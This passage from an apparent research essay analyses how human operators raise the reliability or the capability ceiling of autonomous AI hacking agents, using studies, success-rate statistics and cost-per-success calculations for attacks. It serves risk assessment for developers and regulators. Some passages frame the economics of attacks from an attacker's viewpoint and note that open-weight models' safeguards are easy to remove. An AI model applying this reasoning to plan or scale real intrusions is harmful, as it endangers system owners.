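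The agent gets written hints before the attempt starts, so they can't be tailored to its mistakes as a live operator's advice can. The experiment is therefore closer to a control in which the tester supplies a resource in advance than to a test of a person's judgement.

### How many attempts are enough

In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four models 100 times each, without an operator, against one test machine with three weak services. Complete successes ranged from 25 for a small local model to 85 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. An agent with a 25% success rate fails three attempts in a row 42% of the time, so a few attempts may not reveal how much its results vary. Erdem cites a survey that found earlier studies typically reported 1 to 10 runs per model.

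The reasons for failure also affect how much credit an operator deserves. The small local model declared the job finished too early in 52 runs. A person who told it to carry on could have made it much more reliable, but so might a simple automatic check. Erdem's software already provided some help of this kind, such as detecting when a model was repeating itself and prompting it to move on.

Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 61 runs, and overloaded servers at Anthropic cut the other 39 short. Erdem's first draft wrongly described those interruptions as refusals by the model. A tester who made a similar mistake could credit an operator with a large gain in reliability when the operator had only waited and tried again.

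Detecting differences between conditions also takes many attempts. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) compared four levels of written documentation for an agent, with three attempts per challenge. Excluding the challenges that the agent always solved, its success rate was 22 percentage points higher with the fullest documentation than with the shortest, but with 18 attempts per condition the gap could easily have been chance. More help was not always better, since in some runs with the fullest documentation the agent seemed to forget things and ignore its instructions.

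### Comparisons that change more than the operator

Some comparisons between "autonomous" and "human-in-the-loop" systems reveal little about operators, because the person contributes no judgement. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of PentestGPT, a tool for penetration testing (authorised attacks that check a system's defences). In the older version, a person runs the commands the model proposes and reports the output, while the newer one runs by itself.

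The newer version, with Claude Opus 4.8, solved all three test machines. The older one, with the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, never finished two of them. These results don't show that removing the person helped, because the rules had not allowed the person to choose actions, correct the model or change the plan, and the model and software changed at the same time. Lovelace and colleagues say they can't separate these causes.

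In another experiment, Lovelace and colleagues gave each system a record of what it had already explored, much as an operator might remind an agent of its earlier findings. Neither system did better. In the stalled runs they reviewed from the older system, the agent often had the evidence it needed but never turned it into a plan. On targets like these, a suggestion about what to try next would probably help more than a reminder, though the researchers did not test one.

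*APT-Agent* (2026) reports an even larger gap in favour of autonomy. Over ten runs on each of seven services, all using GPT-4o, the autonomous agent succeeded 84% of the time and PentestGPT with a human operator succeeded 19% of the time. However, the two systems also differed in their software, and the testers counted any PentestGPT run that needed more than three interventions as a failure, possibly including some of the runs in which a person's help mattered most.

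Even people who are free to intervene may not do so. In the university contest, participants rejected fewer than 1% of the commands their chat assistant suggested. The median time between a suggestion and the participant's reply with the output was 23 seconds. Many participants were probably only relaying commands and output between the assistant and the computer, so counting them as operators would overstate how much direction the assistant received.

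*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes an agent tested against more than 10,000 human teams on 89 problems from picoCTF, a competition for beginners. The agent ranked above the 88th percentile alone and reached the 94th with a person's help. These rankings don't show whether the improvement came from a few problems the agent had never solved alone or from more consistent success on many others.

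Large datasets don't help with this comparison if they don't include agents working alone. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, compared 1,337 human-only teams with 156 AI-agent teams in the NeuroGrid contest. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on an analysis of 1,078 teams, 120 of which used agents, over 36 challenges. Experienced teams gained considerably from agents, while less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes.

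That difference suggests that an agent's results depend on who directs it. But the analysis compares teams that used agents with teams that did not, so, like an uplift study, it measures what agents add to people rather than what people add to agents.

### How long a ceiling lasts

Two RAND studies of the same challenges show how quickly a target can become possible to hack. The first, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), reports a randomised trial run between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants had access to leading AI models. The challenges included three complete attack chains, in which each step depended on earlier ones.

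On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. The estimated uplift for complete chains was generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), RAND then gave the same challenges to an agent, Claude Code, using the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Its instructions contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person stepped in only to deal with hung processes.

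The trial participants had eight hours to work on the harder challenges, with chatbots that were at the frontier in August 2025. The retest used agents available in April 2026, so within about eight months an agent with almost no help had exceeded what those people and chatbots could do together. An expert who could have guided a weaker agent through one of the harder chains in 2025 would have had little to add to Claude Code's results by the following spring. Any claim that an operator raised the ceiling therefore needs to specify the date as well as the model.

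The trial doesn't show when agents first became able to solve these challenges, because it had no agent-alone condition. The 2025 models might already have solved some of the chains if RAND had let them act as agents instead of chatbots. Safety refusals also hindered the participants with AI access, half of whom had at least one request refused.

Some evidence from the university contest supports this possibility. The human teams could chat with the same Claude models that powered the autonomous agents, and the best agents still beat most of the teams. RAND could test the idea by running the 2025 models in Claude Code on the original challenges. If the models succeeded, the obstacle in the trial would have been how people and models worked together, not the models' ability.

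The agent did not work entirely alone in the retest either, because a person restarted hung processes. This requires no hacking skill, but some attempts might have failed without it. A tester could replace the person with software that restarts any process that stops responding. Solving every challenge shows that p is above zero on each, but only repeated attempts would show how reliable the agent is.

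If the agent proves reliable, these challenges can no longer measure an operator's contribution. Sperisen and colleagues recommend harder tests with defenders who can detect and respond to an attack. Such tests would cost more, and the results would depend on the defenders' skill, so a fair comparison would need equally skilled defenders in both conditions.

The retest also included attempts that were not independent, because one model used progress that a different model had already made on a target, which saved time and money. Suppose one agent can complete only the first half of an attack and another can complete only the second half. Each has p = 0 from a fresh start, but the second agent will succeed if it inherits the first one's work. As with any false success, a tester who didn't notice the inherited work would mistake an operator's ceiling-raising help on that target for reliability-raising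 help.

Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by resetting their targets between runs, but owners of real systems often can't. Sperisen and colleagues warn that if an organisation only partly repairs a system after an intrusion, a later agent may be able to break in faster and more cheaply than test results suggest.

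## Whether only ceiling-raising help should count as added danger

Testers who count only help that opens new targets can underestimate how much danger an operator adds. Reliability-raising help matters to an attacker who has one chance at a closely watched system, and a more reliable agent also lets an attacker reach more victims with the same resources. Ignoring this help is roughly right for an attacker who wants to get into a particular weakly defended system and can keep trying, because that attacker can rerun an unreliable agent until it succeeds.

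### The argument from cheap retries

The argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. An attacker whose agent fails can try again.
2. Trying again is cheap.
3. A failed attempt leaves the target as it was.
4. So an agent that sometimes succeeds will get in eventually, and low reliability is no barrier.
5. So only help that opens new targets adds danger.

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* makes a detailed case for the first four steps, though only for some attackers. It doesn't cover the fifth step, because it is about how to report test results and doesn't compare kinds of operator help. Irregular proposes measuring expected cost per success, the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones, and gives two examples from its own tests of a leading model.

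| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting misused cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known weakness | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 |

A success rate of 1.7% is low, but many criminals could afford $224. Irregular argues that testers should treat a challenge as practically solved when a small chance of success comes at a manageable cost.

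Irregular interprets a record of no successes differently, as a "likely capability threshold". Above zero, the success rate only affects how much a success costs. By this standard, an operator who raises the rate from 0% to 1% would matter more than one who raises it from 1% to 50%.

A finite run of failures can't establish that threshold. Irregular wants testers who record no successes to report how much they spent before giving up, including any spending on human help. A task still unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2.

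The upper bound on p given earlier implies a minimum expected cost per success. Since n straight failures put p below about 3/n, a tester who spends $10,000 without a success can be 95% confident that each success would cost at least about $3,300 on average, a third of the amount spent. That would deter only some attackers.

### How cheap another attempt is

An unlucky attacker would pay more than the average cost. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, an attacker would need about 175 runs at the cryptography challenge, costing roughly $670, and 71 runs at the network challenge, costing about $2,850. These totals are about three times the expected costs, but many groups could still afford them.

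The estimates may also be imprecise. Irregular doesn't give the number of runs, but one success in 24 would produce a rate of about 4.16%. If that was the result, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success could be between about $190 and $38,000.

The cost per success also depends on the length of each run. In its work with Irregular, AISI found that on difficult challenges this cost first falls as the budget per run grows, because very short runs seldom succeed. It later rises, because the extra budget mostly prolongs runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake. An attacker who finds the cheapest run length may therefore pay less per success than a tester reports.

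The metric leaves out other costs entirely. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* reports that an agent solved most of its challenges for less than $10 per success, but notes that this figure excludes much of the cost of a real operation, such as developing the agent.

Computing costs are often low enough that a skilled operator's time costs more than the retries it saves. Suppose each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and an operator's help adds w to that cost and raises the probability to q. The assisted agent is cheaper per success only if (c + w)/q < c/p, which means w < c × (q/p − 1).

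If each attempt costs $85, Operator A in the ten-target example is worth up to $255 per attempt on target 7, where the success rate rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The operator is worth up to about $113 on target 5, where the rate rises from 0.3 to 0.7, but only about $9 on target 1, where it rises from 0.9 to 1. That $9 is less than six minutes' pay at $100 an hour. If an attempt cost $1.19, as AISI estimated for DeepSeek V4-Pro on one of its ranges, the same improvement on target 7 would be worth less than $4.

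So an attacker with a cheap agent often has little reason to hire someone who only makes it more reliable. This supports the argument from cheap retries. (It applies less to attackers who have spare time and no other use for it.)

### Why reliability still affects the number of victims

The fifth step doesn't follow even if an unreliable agent always gets in eventually, because a more reliable agent gets into more systems for the same money. In the ten-target example, the agent alone needs about 24 attempts on average to compromise all seven targets within its reach, which cost about $2,070. With Operator A, it needs about 10, which cost $860 plus the operator's time.

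An attacker with $10,000 and a large supply of similar targets could therefore compromise about 34 systems without Operator A and up to 81 with the operator's unpaid help. The agent was capable of compromising any of the extra victims on its own, but most of them would probably still consider Operator A an added danger.

Irregular itself says that a model would make a real difference if it cut the cost of an attack from $100,000 to $1,000, even if it could do nothing new. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* explains that a software company with 50 employees may be safe from expert attackers mainly because experts spend their time on more valuable targets. Higher success rates lower the expected cost of a compromise, so such companies may become worth attacking.

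### What a failed attempt changes

The premise that a failed attempt leaves the target unchanged holds in most tests because testers reset the target, but in real attacks it depends on the task. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, distinguish "non-stateful" environments, which an attacker can reset or duplicate, from "stateful" ones, which keep a memory of what the attacker did. An attacker analysing a copy of a program on their own computer can start again as often as they like, while one guessing passwords on a live login page may be locked out of the account after a few failures. Wei and colleagues' model of an attack allows only one attempt in a stateful environment.

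Real systems are often somewhere between these extremes. Suppose each failure has a probability d of closing the route for good, and the attacker otherwise keeps trying. The chance of eventually getting in is then:

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

If d is 0, this equals 1 for any p above zero, which is the argument's fourth step. If d is 1, it equals p. The table gives the results for an agent with the success rate in Irregular's cryptography example and for target 7, alone and with Operator A.

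| Chance that a failure closes the route (d) | p = 0.017 | Target 7, alone (p = 0.1) | Target 7, with Operator A (q = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

An agent that succeeds on 1.7% of attempts depends heavily on the target staying the same. If one failure in ten closes the route (d = 0.1), its chance of ever getting in drops to 15%. Operator A's help on target 7 adds 34 percentage points to the chance of eventual success when d is 0.1, but makes no difference when d is 0.

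Some evidence suggests that an active defence can matter this much. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested an attacking agent on the same simulated networks with and without AI defenders. On two networks, of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every flag when there was no defender and none against the most effective defence. On a more complex company network, a defender cut the number of compromised machines by 45% and slowed the attacker by a factor of three.

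These defenders worked from the start and also strengthened the machines, so the results don't isolate the effect of reacting to a failed attempt. Detection alone was also not enough to stop the attacker. A smaller defending model noticed the attacker on the company network ten times faster than the leading model, but it failed to change stolen credentials and locked itself out. The attacker compromised 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

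When AISI ran agents against a staging environment with the same detection systems as its production environment, one basic commercial alerting system flagged none of their activity. For a poorly monitored organisation, d may be close to zero.

Irregular accepts that its metric has limits. Its argument concerns attackers with limited resources who target many systems and don't need every attempt to succeed. When a skilled group, often state-backed, targets one live system, a failed attempt can alert the defenders, lead them to strengthen the system, close the route permanently, or bring legal and political consequences. Irregular says that a very high chance of success within a few attempts may then matter more than cost.

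The type of attacker doesn't determine which case applies. Even a state may be content with a few successes out of many attempts. The 2025 espionage campaign, which Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* describes as state-backed, targeted roughly 30 organisations.

An attacker with one chance can also do some of the retrying beforehand. Wei and colleagues point out that attackers can gather information about a target, build a copy of its behaviour and use the copy to improve the agent. If the copy is accurate, retries on it can replace some of an operator's reliability-raising help on the real system. But an attacker may not know enough about a well-defended network to copy it, and can't learn from a copy how the network's defenders will react.

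### Operators A and B for two attackers

In the ten-target example, both operators raise the average success rate by the same amount. Operator A does this by helping on targets the agent can already compromise, while Operator B helps on the three it can't. Which operator is more dangerous depends on the attacker's goal.

| Attacker's situation | Agent alone | With Operator A | With Operator B |
|---|---|---|---|
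| Up to 16 attempts at each target: average number compromised | 6.8 | 7.0 | 9.8 |
| One attempt at target 4: chance of success | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| One attempt at target 8: chance of success | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| One attempt at a target picked at random: chance of success | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Targets with at least a 0.8 chance in one attempt | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The attacker who can keep trying gains much more from Operator B, who adds three systems to the total, than from Operator A, who adds only 0.2 on average. Without Operator B, this attacker also wastes about $4,080 on 48 attempts against the three targets the agent can't compromise, because the attacker can't tell from repeated failures whether the next attempt might work.

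For an attacker with a single attempt, which operator is more useful depends on the target. Operator A is better for target 4, and Operator B for target 8. If the attacker is equally likely to choose any of the ten targets, regardless of difficulty, the two operators are equally valuable. The average success rate is then the right measure of an operator's contribution, although it hides a lot in other cases.

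A cautious attacker might go ahead only with at least an 80% chance of success, because failure would bring retaliation. The agent alone reaches that threshold on two targets. Operator A adds two more, and Operator B adds one. For the owners of targets 3 and 4, Operator A's help has much the same effect as opening a new target, because an attacker who would have spared them now attacks.

### Ceilings that expire

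An opposing argument is that ceiling-raising help is the less important contribution, because stronger agents soon compromise the targets that older ones could not. An operator who helps an agent compromise a target beyond its own ability may only be bringing forward an attack that agents will manage alone within months.

The limits on what AI can do without human operators have been falling fast. Examples include the RAND retest described in the previous section and AISI's Zero Energy. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route to compromise, and its security controls are stronger. Even so, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the computing cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run at about $50.

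If an operator helps an agent complete hacking tasks ten times as long as it could alone, new agents might match that without help in about 16 months. This rough estimate assumes that progress continues at the rate AISI reported in February 2026, when it estimated that the length of hacking task leading models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, so the operator's lead may be shorter.

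But 16 months is a long time for the owner of a vulnerable system. A developer deciding whether to release a model has to consider the attacks people could carry out while it is in use, even if a later model could carry out the same attacks unaided. Defenders can also use the delay to repair systems before agents can attack them unaided, and an operator who raises the ceiling leaves them less time to do so.

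This matters especially for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI found that the best of them trailed leading closed models by 4 to 7 months, and describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, that gap corresponds to tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. An operator whose help tripled the length of the tasks an open-weight model could handle could close the gap, and the model's safeguards are easy to remove. The developer can't withdraw the model after release, although its added danger shrinks once stronger agents are just as easy to get.

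Reliability-raising help also stops making a difference once an agent succeeds every time without it. And some ceilings may remain for several generations of models. If breaking into a target requires a password that only an insider knows, a more capable agent may still need the insider.

### Which contribution matters for which decision

A developer or regulator who wants to know whether a model could let patient attackers break into new kinds of target should look mainly at the ceiling-raising contribution. They should estimate it for the period in which people will use the model, and test it with operators whom such attackers could realistically recruit. If only a few experts can break into the targets, the number of attacks will depend on how many of those experts are willing to help.

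For forecasting the number of successful attacks, reliability-raising help may matter just as much, because it changes how many systems an attacker can compromise on a fixed budget. The forecast should use the expected cost per success, including the operator's time. It also needs regular updates because costs may fall quickly. Irregular notes that a challenge that costs $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year, which would reduce the computing cost per success as much as a tenfold increase in the success rate.

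The owner of a closely monitored system mostly needs to know the chance that an attacker gets in within the first few attempts. Both contributions can raise that chance. The owner should worry about an operator like A if the agent already succeeds half the time on similar systems, and about an operator like B if it always fails.
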